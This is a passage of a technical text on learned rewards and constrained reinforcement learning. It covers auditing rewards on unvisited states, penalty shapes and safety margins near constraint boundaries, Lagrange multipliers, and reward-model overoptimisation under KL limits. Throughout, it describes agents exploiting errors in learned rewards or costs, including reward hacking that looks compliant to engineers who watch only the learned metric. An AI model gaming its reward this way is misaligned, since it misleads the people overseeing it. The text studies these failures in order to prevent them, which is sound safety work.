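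These findings agree with those of McKinney and colleagues, although one study gives a reason to avoid varied data and the other a reason to use it. Varied comparisons help to fit an accurate reward. In the offline experiments, the recordings also limit where the policy can go, so adding varied behaviour gives the policy more options that a wrong reward could rank too highly. A warehouse robot with a learned reward of 11 at the fire exit is safe if its training treats unrecorded states as worse than any recorded one, but adding recordings of blocked exits to the policy's data without correcting the reward makes it unsafe.

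A drawback of pessimism is that an agent confined to recorded states can combine familiar behaviour in new ways but can't discover strategies that lead beyond those states. Discovering such strategies is one of the main reasons for learning a reward. Li and colleagues add that the data may have the opposite bias, in which case even the correct reward will lead to bad behaviour.

Engineers could build the pessimism into the reward instead. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a training term that lowers the average reward of state–action pairs sampled from outside the data relative to those inside it:

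$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim p}\big[\hat r(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat r(s,a)\big]$$

Here D is the dataset and p is the distribution that supplies the outside examples. Without the second expectation, the model could satisfy the term by giving every state a very low reward. The term can lower scores only for states like those p produces, and it lowers the scores of good new options along with bad ones. The paper's experiments don't use the term, so its practical value is unknown.

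### An audit of unvisited states

These studies suggest an order for checking a reward, starting with the checks that take the least effort. No one has tested the full procedure, and how much checking to do depends on how much damage a wrong choice could do.

Checking coverage means listing the outcomes that matter, including disasters and whatever happens after a run ends, and counting how many comparisons contain each one. Counting the policy's visits isn't enough, since a state may appear in thousands of runs without any rater seeing it. The actions need counting too, because a policy that always does the same thing in a state provides little evidence about the alternatives. If an outcome doesn't appear in 300 independent runs, its rate is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. This helps estimate how often the current policy will cause the outcome, but provides no evidence about the outcome's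 learned reward.

Developers can also test a learned reward model on states that the policy didn't produce. A simulator can place the crate in front of every door, and early versions of the policy or a random policy can supply clumsy behaviour. Where there is no simulator, a learned model of the environment can generate hypothetical runs, as Siddharth Reddy and colleagues did in 2020 to get more informative labels from people. The results can then be sorted by learned reward and inspected from the top. Anything that outranks the best known outcome is either a discovery or an error, and a person has to decide which. The reviewer also needs to check that disasters rank far enough below acceptable outcomes, because only the fire exit's low score keeps the robot away from it. An ensemble can help the reviewer choose which states to inspect, because disagreement between its members indicates a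 lack of data. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the members may have learned the same mistake.

One way to check a learned reward is to freeze it and train fresh agents on it. This check should use several agents and several separately fitted rewards, because in the two-room experiment one fit could produce an excellent agent and the next a useless one. The agents should start from different policies and train in a simulator, where a blocked exit does no harm, and people should judge them by their behavior rather than their learned return. If the agents train offline, Li and colleagues also recommend training others with zero, random and reversed rewards to see how badly the worst of them performs. If even those agents do well, much of the success of the agents trained on the learned reward comes from the data.

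Some of the fresh agents should train for much longer than the original did, because the corrected blood-sugar reward passed at the original training length and failed only well beyond it.

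## Setting a penalty near a constraint boundary

To prevent harmful behaviour, engineers usually combine a learned reward with a *constraint*, such as a speed limit or a cap on expected damage. They subtract a *penalty* from the reward when the agent breaks the constraint. The agent then maximises the reward minus the penalty, so a badly chosen penalty can change which outcome it ranks highest, just as an error in the reward can.

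Suppose the warehouse robot's reward equals its speed x in metres per second, and its designers cap the speed at 1 metre per second because people walk in the aisles. The problem is then to maximise x subject to x ≤ 1. The best permitted speed is 1, which is on the constraint boundary.

The same happens with any limit on expected cost that the best policy overall would break. Expected cost, like return, is linear in a policy's visit counts. If a permitted policy's cost is below the limit, shifting its visit counts slightly towards those of the best policy overall raises its return while keeping it permitted. The best permitted policy must therefore have a cost exactly at the limit, where even a tiny error in the estimated cost can determine whether the top-ranked policy is permitted.

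A limit on expected cost doesn't restrict any single run. A robot that drives at a speed of 0.5 in half its runs and 1.5 in the other half meets a limit of 1 on average speed, but the people in the aisles may have expected it to stay within that limit on every run.

### Three shapes of penalty

A quadratic penalty of weight ρ changes the robot's objective to

$$x - \rho\,[x-1]_+^2$$

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. Above the limit, the slope of this objective is 1 − 2ρ(x − 1), which reaches zero at x = 1 + 1/(2ρ). The robot drives at 1.1 if ρ is 5 and at 1.01 if ρ is 50. No finite weight brings it down to 1, because the penalty is flat at the boundary while the reward is still rising.

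A linear penalty, ρ[x − 1]₊, has a sharp corner at the boundary. Beyond it, each extra unit of speed adds 1 to the reward and ρ to the penalty. The robot therefore stops accelerating at exactly 1 if ρ is greater than 1, but drives as fast as its motor allows if ρ is less than 1.

A logarithmic barrier of weight μ adds μ log(1 − x) to the reward. This term falls without limit as x approaches 1, so the best speed stays below the boundary at 1 − μ, or 0.9 when μ is 0.1. The barrier is undefined at or beyond the boundary, so training must start from a permitted policy.

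The right-hand column below gives the results when the reward is kx instead of x.

| Penalty | Speed when the reward is x | Speed when the reward is kx |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, weight ρ | 1 + 1/(2ρ) | 1 + k/(2ρ) |
| Linear, weight ρ | 1 if ρ > 1, top speed if ρ < 1 | 1 if ρ > k, top speed if ρ < k |
| Logarithmic barrier, weight μ | 1 − μ | 1 − μ/k |

Multiplying a reward by 3 doesn't change how it ranks policies, but subtracting a fixed penalty from the scaled reward can give a different ranking than subtracting it from the original. For example, a linear penalty with a weight of 2 holds the robot at the limit when the reward is multiplied by k = 1, but not when k = 3. Refitting a learned reward to new comparisons can change its scale, so a weight that worked with the old reward may fail with the new one.

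A very large penalty weight makes training harder. Gradient ascent on the quadratic objective is stable only if the step size is below 1/ρ, so a weight ten times as large requires steps a tenth as long. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out that the large weights linear penalties rely on can amplify errors in the estimated gradient. They also note that barrier methods tend to give suboptimal policies in practice.

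The slowdown can be milder than this arithmetic suggests. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) trained an agent to explore a small grid world as evenly as possible while keeping to a safety limit. As they raised the weight of a quadratic penalty from 0.005 to 100, violations fell steadily, and once the weight was large enough to enforce the limit, how evenly the agent explored hardly changed. Training took 10,000 epochs instead of 2,200, less than five times as long for a weight 20,000 times as large. In their theory, keeping the expected violation below ε requires a weight proportional to 1/ε, the same relation as in the robot example. However, the agent's designers knew the limit exactly, which they wouldn't with a learned cost.

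### When the boundary itself is wrong

Suppose the robot's cost model is learned from people's judgements of which runs looked unsafe, and it places the boundary at 1 + δ instead of 1. With a linear penalty, the robot drives at 1 + δ however large the weight. With a quadratic penalty, it drives at 1 + δ + 1/(2ρ), so increasing the weight ρ brings it closer to 1 + δ but doesn't correct the error in the boundary.

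The remedy is a *safety margin*, which moves the enforced limit inwards by some amount m. With a linear penalty, the robot then drives at 1 + δ − m, which is permitted if m is at least δ. With a quadratic penalty, the margin must also cover the overshoot of 1/(2ρ), so if δ is 0.05 and ρ is 50, m must be at least 0.06. If the cost model had instead put the boundary too low, at 0.95, the same margin would slow the robot to 0.90, even though it is allowed to drive at 1.

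The margin also depends on how many plans the agent compares. Suppose 100 plans all have the robot driving at 1.2, which is 0.2 over the limit, and the cost model's errors on them are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each plan has a 2.3% chance of an error below −0.2, which would make it look permitted. On average, about two of the 100 will look permitted, and the chance that at least one does is 90%. Any such plan earns more than every plan that really is permitted, so the agent will choose one of them. This is the optimizer's curse, caused by errors in costs instead of rewards.

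A margin of 0.13 cuts the chance that any of the 100 plans looks permitted to about 5%. With 10,000 plans, the same protection requires a margin of 0.24. Margins also exclude good plans: a margin of 0.13 would reject about four in five of the plans that drive at a legal 0.95. Improving the cost model, where possible, sacrifices far fewer good plans. If the standard deviation of the errors were 0.05, the chance that any of the 100 plans looks permitted would be 0.3% with no margin.

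### Cost models fitted to comparisons

An engineer can fit a cost model like a reward model, by asking which of two runs was safer and applying the Bradley–Terry formula. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, tested the effect of training agents under such costs. They also labelled each run safe or unsafe, and fitted the model to give safe runs a total cost below zero and unsafe runs a total cost above zero. The agent then had to keep its expected learned cost at or below zero.

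In three simulated navigation tasks, the robot must reach a goal, push an object or press a button without hitting obstacles. The table gives the trained agents' true cost, with their return in brackets. RLSF is an earlier method that learns a cost from feedback on short segments of behaviour. The last column shows Li and colleagues' proposed method.

| Task | True limit | Trained on true cost | Standard Bradley–Terry cost | RLSF | Proposed method |
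|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) | 18.5 (23.4) |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) | 34.9 (3.2) |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) | 37.5 (8.7) |

With the standard model, true costs ended 20% to 35% over the limit. Li and colleagues interpret the training curves as showing that every agent satisfied the constraint it trained on, so an engineer who monitored only the learned cost would have seen no violation. The RLSF agents were so cautious that they achieved very little. In three walking and running tasks with speed limits, the standard model did much better, with true costs of 4.9 to 5.9 against a limit of 5.

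Li and colleagues' explanation is that comparisons determine the order of costs, while the constraint depends on their average. One collision often leads to others, so a few runs have a very high cost. Suppose nine runs in ten cost 10 and the tenth costs 150, which gives an average of 24 and breaks a limit of 20. If the fitted model gives the bad run a cost of 60, it still ranks every pair correctly, but the average falls to 15 and the policy appears to meet the limit. Comparisons failed to distinguish a penalty of −5 from one of −20 for a blocked fire exit for the same reason.

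The proposed method requires unsafe runs to score above a positive number instead of just above zero. Li and colleagues prove that this raises the learned cost of every unsafe run during training, which makes high costs more common. The requirement acts as a margin that grows with the share of unsafe runs. The number still needs tuning. A value of 1 worked well on Goal and Push, but 0.1 was too small and 2 made the agent over-cautious. While the policy trains, the method adjusts the number to bring the predicted share of unsafe runs closer to the share in a small batch of new labels.

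When Li and colleagues fitted the cost model only once, without those new labels, the agents ended at 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both over the limit. The cost model had learned from runs that no longer resembled those of the trained policy.

They also tried the simpler remedy of training with a lower limit. On Goal, setting the standard model's limit at 18, 15 or 10 instead of 20 reduced the true cost but gave up more reward than the proposed method. A plain margin is therefore a workable fallback when the cost model is biased, but fixing the bias works better. They also assumed that raters make no mistakes, and real raters would add errors.

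Evidence for language models is thinner. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on data from Safe RLHF, an earlier method that fits a reward to helpfulness and a separate cost to harm. With another language model as judge, the new method had a win rate of 82% for harmlessness, compared with 77% for Safe RLHF, and the two were nearly equal on helpfulness. Li and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. Their cost figures come from a learned cost model, so nobody knows whether either trained model kept to a limit that people would recognise.

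### Penalties that start before the boundary

A penalty that applies only after a collision gives the agent no information about how close it came to one, so designers often add a *proximity penalty*, which grows as the agent nears the boundary. This is reward shaping, because the designers object only to the collision itself.

An ordinary proximity penalty can reorder permitted states. Suppose the robot loses 2 for every unit of speed above 0.8. Driving at 1 now scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and driving at 0.8 scores 0.8, so the best permitted speed drops from 1 to 0.8. Driving at 0.65 also ranks above driving at 1. A penalty of less than 1 per unit would keep the speeds in order, but a designer must know how quickly the reward rises to choose it.

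A penalty can also have side effects on behaviour it doesn't cover. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars to cross junctions without traffic lights. They added a penalty that rises as the car gets too close to other vehicles for its size and speed. At the lowest traffic density, collisions fell from 35.5% of runs to 19.6%, and successful crossings rose from 64% to 73%. But the car left the road in 7.3% of runs, up from 0.2%. In the densest traffic, road exits rose from none to 12.8%. Leaving the road already carried at least as large a penalty as a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues regard the exits as a necessary trade-off, but counting only collisions would have overstated the improvement.

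One form of shaping avoids the reordering. Let the *potential* Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and give the agent an extra reward for each move from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding this reward preserves the optimal policies. The reason is that nearly all the terms cancel over a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

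If the potential is zero at the end of every run, or the run never ends and the potential is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

To convert the robot's proximity penalty, we can set the potential to −2[x − 0.8]₊, which is −0.4 at a speed of 1. With γ = 0.9, speeding up from rest to 1 gives an immediate penalty of 0.36. Each later step at that speed gives a reward of 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.4 = 0.04. The discounted sum of these rewards is 0.36, so they fully cancel the early penalty. If the run instead ended at speed 1 and the designers forgot to set the final potential to zero, part of the penalty would remain and slower driving would look better than it should.

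Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only for the reward it is added to, so if the learned boundary is in the wrong place, shaping preserves the wrong optimal policy. The guarantee also doesn't cover a policy whose training stops before it reaches the optimum. A designer who wants to discourage near misses, for example because they frighten people, should penalize them in the reward itself.

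### Comparing a crash with staying parked

Published rewards for self-driving cars show how easily designers get these choices wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training driving agents. Designers wrote the rewards in these papers by hand, so the errors didn't come from fitting comparisons. At least 13 of the 19 used shaping, such as rewards for staying in the middle of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. For the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely, none of the papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policies.

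One way to test a reward function is to check whether it puts obvious pairs in the right order. Suppose a car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination in one run, and stays parked in the other. Nearly everyone would prefer the second run, but of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the run with the crash a higher return.

The two that passed still had to get the size of the gap right. A reward is neutral between staying parked and driving at some risk of a crash, and that *indifference point* shows how much danger it tolerates. If q is the chance of a crash, the neutral risk satisfies

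$$G_{\text{parked}} = (1-q)\,G_{\text{arrive}} + q\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose arriving earns 10, a crash earns −100 and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of a crash on each trip, q, satisfies 10(1 − q) = 100q, so q is 10/110, or about 9%. A car that crashes on one trip in twelve would therefore rank above a parked one. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway through on average, the break-even rate is one crash every 105 kilometres.

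Knox and colleagues converted the nine rewards to kilometres per crash and compared them with American accident records. Even under the strictest reward, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine came from a paper about a racing video game, so real-world standards apply only to the other eight.

A crash penalty of 100 is much less severe than it looks beside a reward of 10. For the agent to break even when it crashes on one trip in a million, the penalty would have to be about 10 million. A fair objection is that, with a penalty this large, an unskilled agent would correctly conclude that it should never move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves. The small penalty is then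 temporary shaping, and the final reward still reflects the risk people accept.

Small penalties that accumulate can also outweigh a large one. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind an obstacle that loses a little reward for every moment without progress. If the car loses 1 point for each step it waits and 100 for a crash, waiting more than 100 steps scores worse than crashing immediately. Their own reward function avoids this by letting a run time out without a penalty.

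The neutral risk is a particular problem for learned rewards, because ordinary comparisons can't determine whether the penalty for a crash should be 100 or 10 million. Asking raters to compare gambles would be more informative. A rater could choose between a car that stays parked and one that crashes on one trip in 1,000, then one in 100,000, and so on until the choice changes. People are poor at judging small probabilities, so accident statistics or an explicit policy decision may be a better basis for setting the penalties for the rarest disasters.

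### Multipliers that lag behind the policy

A linear penalty works only if its weight exceeds the slope of the reward, which engineers often don't know. A *Lagrange multiplier* method searches for the weight during training. It subtracts λ(x − 1) from the robot's reward and adjusts the multiplier λ after each update of the policy:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big[\lambda_k + \eta\,(x_k - 1)\big]_+$$

The multiplier rises while the robot is over the limit and falls while it is under. For other tasks, the measured expected cost minus its limit replaces x − 1.

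In the example, the correct multiplier is 1, where the reward for extra speed balances the penalty. But the objective is then x − (x − 1) = 1 at every speed, so the robot has no incentive to stay at the limit. The multiplier also reacts late. It stays at zero until the robot exceeds the limit, and the robot doesn't slow down until the multiplier passes 1. If both speed and multiplier start at zero and follow their gradients with a step size of 0.01, the speed climbs to about 2, falls to about 0, and repeats this cycle about every 630 updates. Most real objectives are curved, which damps the swings but doesn't remove the lag.

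The robot's average speed over a cycle is 1, so it would seem to obey the limit if judged by its average. Wolf and colleagues criticise the guarantees for an earlier multiplier method because they apply to averages over training, in which violations can cancel out. Engineers deploy one policy, usually the last, and its place in the cycle is a matter of luck. In the last 1,000 epochs of the grid-world experiment, 97% of the policies that Wolf and colleagues trained with their quadratic penalty were within 0.1 of meeting the limit, compared with 65% for the multiplier method, whose settings they had tuned. With a tolerance of 0.01, the figures were 92% and 51%.

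CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimization), the algorithm that Belouadah and colleagues propose, adds a faster correction that acts only when the policy breaks the limit. Let g be the expected cost minus the limit. If ∇g is the gradient of g with respect to the policy's parameters, the shortest step back to the boundary has a length of about g/‖∇g‖. A steep constraint therefore calls for a short step, and a flat one for a long step. The algorithm replaces the multiplier with

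$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{[g]_+}{\|\nabla g\|^2}$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation to remove. The extra term is zero for every permitted policy, so it doesn't move the solution. In the robot example, where the gradient is 1, an α of 0.85 lowers the first peak in speed from 2 to about 1.6 and the second to about 1.13.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five training runs for each. On most tasks, CSPO had the highest return of the methods that kept to the limit. In PointGoal, where a simple robot must reach targets while avoiding hazards, CSPO had a return of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, and the ordinary multiplier method had a return of 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, FOCOPS kept to the limit with a return of 2,871, higher than CSPO's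 2,008.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from adjusting to steepness. The closest comparison is APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to a multiplier but doesn't adjust to steepness. CSPO earned 9% more reward than APPO with a four-legged robot but only 3% more on PointGoal, where the uncertainty intervals overlap. CSPO also returned to the limit more slowly where the constraint was steep, taking about six epochs instead of two on the humanoid robot. It deliberately takes shorter steps there to avoid overshooting.

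The algorithm needs good estimates of the cost gradient, which are hard to get when violations are rare or sudden. All nine tasks used known costs. When the cost is learned, returning to the boundary faster and more steadily helps only if the boundary is in the right place.

A multiplier can fail simply because another part of training doesn't apply it. Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, found this when they combined reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm that bred a population of policies. The learner's reward included a penalty for violations, but the evolutionary algorithm selected policies by reward alone and filled the learner's data with their behaviour. Hu and colleagues fixed the problem by ranking the population on both reward and violations. Best-of-n selection could cause a similar problem if engineers train a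 language model with a penalty and then pick among its answers by reward alone.

### Choosing the shape, margin and weight

Engineers first decide whether the limit applies to every run or only to the average, because a multiplier on expected cost can't enforce a limit on single runs. They then choose the penalty's shape. A barrier suits training on real equipment if the initial policy is within the limit and the cost estimate is good. In a simulator, where violations during training do no harm, engineers can use a multiplier with a quadratic term and don't have to guess the slope of the reward. A linear penalty is the simplest choice if they can put an upper bound on that slope. A quadratic penalty trains more smoothly, and a margin can cover its overshoot.

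The margin should come before the weight, and it requires measurements near the boundary. People can label runs that the cost model places just inside the limit, since these are the ones that an error would wrongly admit. If the model underestimates costs there by b on average, with a spread of σ, and v is the smallest violation that matters, a reasonable starting margin is

$$m = b + z\sigma - v$$

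For a 5% chance of admitting any bad plan, z is about 3.3 when the agent compares 100 plans and 4.4 when it compares 10,000. With no bias, a spread of 0.1 and a smallest violation of 0.2, this gives the earlier margins of 0.13 and 0.24. Assuming Gaussian errors is optimistic, and a training run doesn't choose from a fixed list, so the number of plans is partly a guess.

For a linear penalty, the weight must exceed the most reward that the agent can gain per unit of extra cost. With a quadratic penalty, the agent overshoots by that same figure divided by 2ρ, so engineers should add this amount to the margin. They should recalculate the weight whenever they refit the reward. Before training, they can compute the returns for disaster, doing nothing and success, then use them to find the neutral risk, the chance of disaster at which the agent is indifferent between trying and doing nothing. This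 check takes minutes and would have caught most of the faults that Knox and colleagues found.

Tests after training should use the policy that will be deployed, not an average over checkpoints. People should label a fresh sample of its runs and compare the share that are truly over the limit with the share the cost model predicts. If the true share is higher, the cost model needs refitting on the new labels, and the margin should stay wider until the two shares agree. The labelers should also look for near-copies of the forbidden outcome, which the agent may have turned to instead.

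## Limiting optimisation and noticing a reversal during training

When engineers train a policy against a fixed learned reward, the learned return usually rises for as long as training continues. The true return often rises with it at first, then levels off and falls, a pattern researchers call *overoptimisation*. Training already computes the learned return, but engineers need people, a simulator or some other check on the results to track the true return.

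### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of this pattern in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

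Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in true reward closely followed one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors reduce it, and their values differ between methods. Gao and his co-authors found both formulas by trial and error. They had seen results for only up to 1,000 answers per prompt when they proposed the first, but it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

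Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak, at d = α/2β for best-of-n selection and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Suppose the true reward has risen by 0.8 at d = 1 and by 1.2 at d = 2. Both formulas fit these two measurements exactly, but they predict very different peaks:

| | Best-of-n formula | Reinforcement learning formula |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | about 35 |
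| Largest gain in true reward | 1.25 | about 1.70 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 25 | 256 |

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may be far too large for the other. They advise against using divergence to compare methods.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, which postponed the fall in true reward. More comparisons also helped, but reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. In a test of only two policy sizes, the policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

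The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the fall in quality as judged by GPT-4.

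Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds. Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall. If the true reward is Gaussian and the learned reward adds independent Gaussian noise, a fixed share of any gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward, so the true reward keeps rising. Their experiment leaves out the errors that human raters make, so a policy trained on human comparisons has more errors to exploit.

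### How much optimisation the comparisons support

Gao and his co-authors could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Suppose that the true rewards of possible answers are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K can do about as well as one that picks the best of e^K answers, which gains at most σ√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and say nothing about the rest, so the policy can't do better than the best answer among those 2M. If a fraction p of answers is relevant to any one prompt, the gain satisfies

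$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the second term by about 2.3, so the divergence can usefully increase by only that much. Any further divergence moves the policy away from its initial behaviour without any information about which direction is better. The gain also grows slowly with the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

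Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward. They fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest true reward that optimisation reached with each. A curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted just as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

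These tests selected the best of n answers or reweighted sampled answers, and none trained a policy with reinforcement learning. The rule describes how a KL budget should grow with the data, but it can't be used to set the budget in the first place. An engineer still has to measure where the peak is once, and can then use the rule to estimate how far a larger dataset might move it.

The theory also implies that optimisation can lower the expected true reward only if the reward model scores some answers higher than the evidence warrants. In the construction that comes close to the upper limit, each answer's learned reward equals its expected true reward given the comparisons, so with further optimisation the expected true reward can level off but can't fall.

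### Where the two rewards part

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how a fall can start suddenly. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper builds on the picture behind the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, in which each policy is a point in the space of visit counts and each reward is a direction. The points fill a solid with flat faces. Once we discard the part of each reward that no change of policy can affect, the angle between the two rewards' directions measures how far they disagree.

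A flat field with a fence around it can stand in for the solid. The learned reward points due east and the true reward points 30° north of east. A walker starts in the middle and heads east. Each metre adds 1 to the learned return and cos 30°, or 0.87, to the true return. Both returns would rise for any angle between the two rewards below 90°. Then the walker reaches a stretch of fence that runs 70° south of east. Each metre along it still adds cos 70°, or 0.34, to the learned return, but changes the true return by cos 100°, or −0.17. The rewards are the same as before, but the fence blocks the way east, and the best remaining direction for the learned reward lowers the true return.

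The same picture gives a stopping rule. Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the learned reward, and the true reward lies within θ of the learned one. In the worst case, the step makes an angle of φ + θ with the true reward. The true return can fall only if that sum exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Since cos φ is the gain in learned return per unit of distance, relative to the largest possible gain, training should stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

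$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1})-\hat J(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \hat R\rVert$$

F is the visit counts, and R̂ is the learned reward without the part that no policy can affect. With θ = 30°, the rule ends training when the learned return rises at less than half its steepest possible rate, so the walker stops at the fence.

If θ is an upper limit on the angle, the true return can't fall before training stops. If the rate of learned gain also never rises along the path, as in steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy with the best worst case on that path. But if the true angle is larger than θ, the policy can end up as bad as it would have been without the rule.

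The rule can sacrifice true reward because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle. If the true reward had pointed 30° south of east instead, following the fence would have added 0.77 per metre, and stopping would have given that up. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids and random networks of states. It prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments. They made their faulty rewards by blending each true reward with a random one, so this percentage doesn't estimate how often rewards fitted to human comparisons fail.

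Stopping this early makes sense when a fall in true return would be disastrous and a mediocre policy would be acceptable. For a language model, nobody can compute visit counts over all possible texts, and the angle is hard to estimate for any large system. The rule still suggests recording how quickly the learned return rises as behaviour changes. When behaviour keeps changing but the learned return rises ever more slowly, each further step is more likely to reduce the true return.

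### What a KL penalty can't control

Most developers limit optimisation with a KL penalty instead. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. Policies at the same KL divergence had the same true reward with or without the penalty, although the penalised policies had a higher learned reward. An engineer who compared them by learned reward would have mistakenly seen an improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

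A more serious weakness appears when the learned reward is *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(\hat r > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0$$

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy and has a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward while its KL divergence from the initial policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

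The proof constructs the policy. Choose a very high score x, and raise the total probability of all answers above it to c/x. These answers then contribute at least c to the average. The cost in divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{x}\log\frac{c/x}{P(\hat r > x)}$$

Suppose P(r̂ > x) is x⁻³ and c is 10. With x = 1,000, the new policy gives an extreme answer 1% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.15. With x = 100,000, it gives one 0.01% of the time, and the divergence is about 0.002. The average learned reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. If P(r̂ > x) were e⁻ˣ, the divergence would be about 10 for either value of x, and the penalty would work as intended.

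If the true reward has no heavy tail, a policy so close to the initial one can't gain much true reward. So the learned reward grows without limit while the true reward gets no better than at the start. The normalising constant in the exponential reweighting formula is also infinite for every penalty weight, so the formula doesn't define a policy, and the penalised objective has no best policy.

The theorem assumes that each action leads to a definite next state and that the return depends only on the final state. Both assumptions suit a language model that receives a score for its complete answer. The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent of the true reward. But it proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the learned reward and the divergence. A language model with a limited answer length has finitely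 many possible answers, so its scores have a maximum and can at most resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over a wide range. Capping the learned reward rules out the failure, but a cap distorts tasks where rare but huge gains or losses matter, such as trading shares.

The little evidence about real reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly Gaussian, as did the larger model's scores on answers from a chat model, but the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for text that the larger model overrated found nothing that a policy could use to raise its score much. Producing the best result 1% of the time would require a divergence of over 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. However, two models from 2024 or earlier can't represent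 today's reward models, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

### Errors that are worse for bad answers

The true reward can fall even when errors have light tails. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyse best-of-n selection when the true reward is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As n grows, the true reward keeps improving with Gaussian errors, levels off below the maximum with Laplace errors (which have exponential tails), and returns to the average of a randomly chosen answer with heavy-tailed errors.

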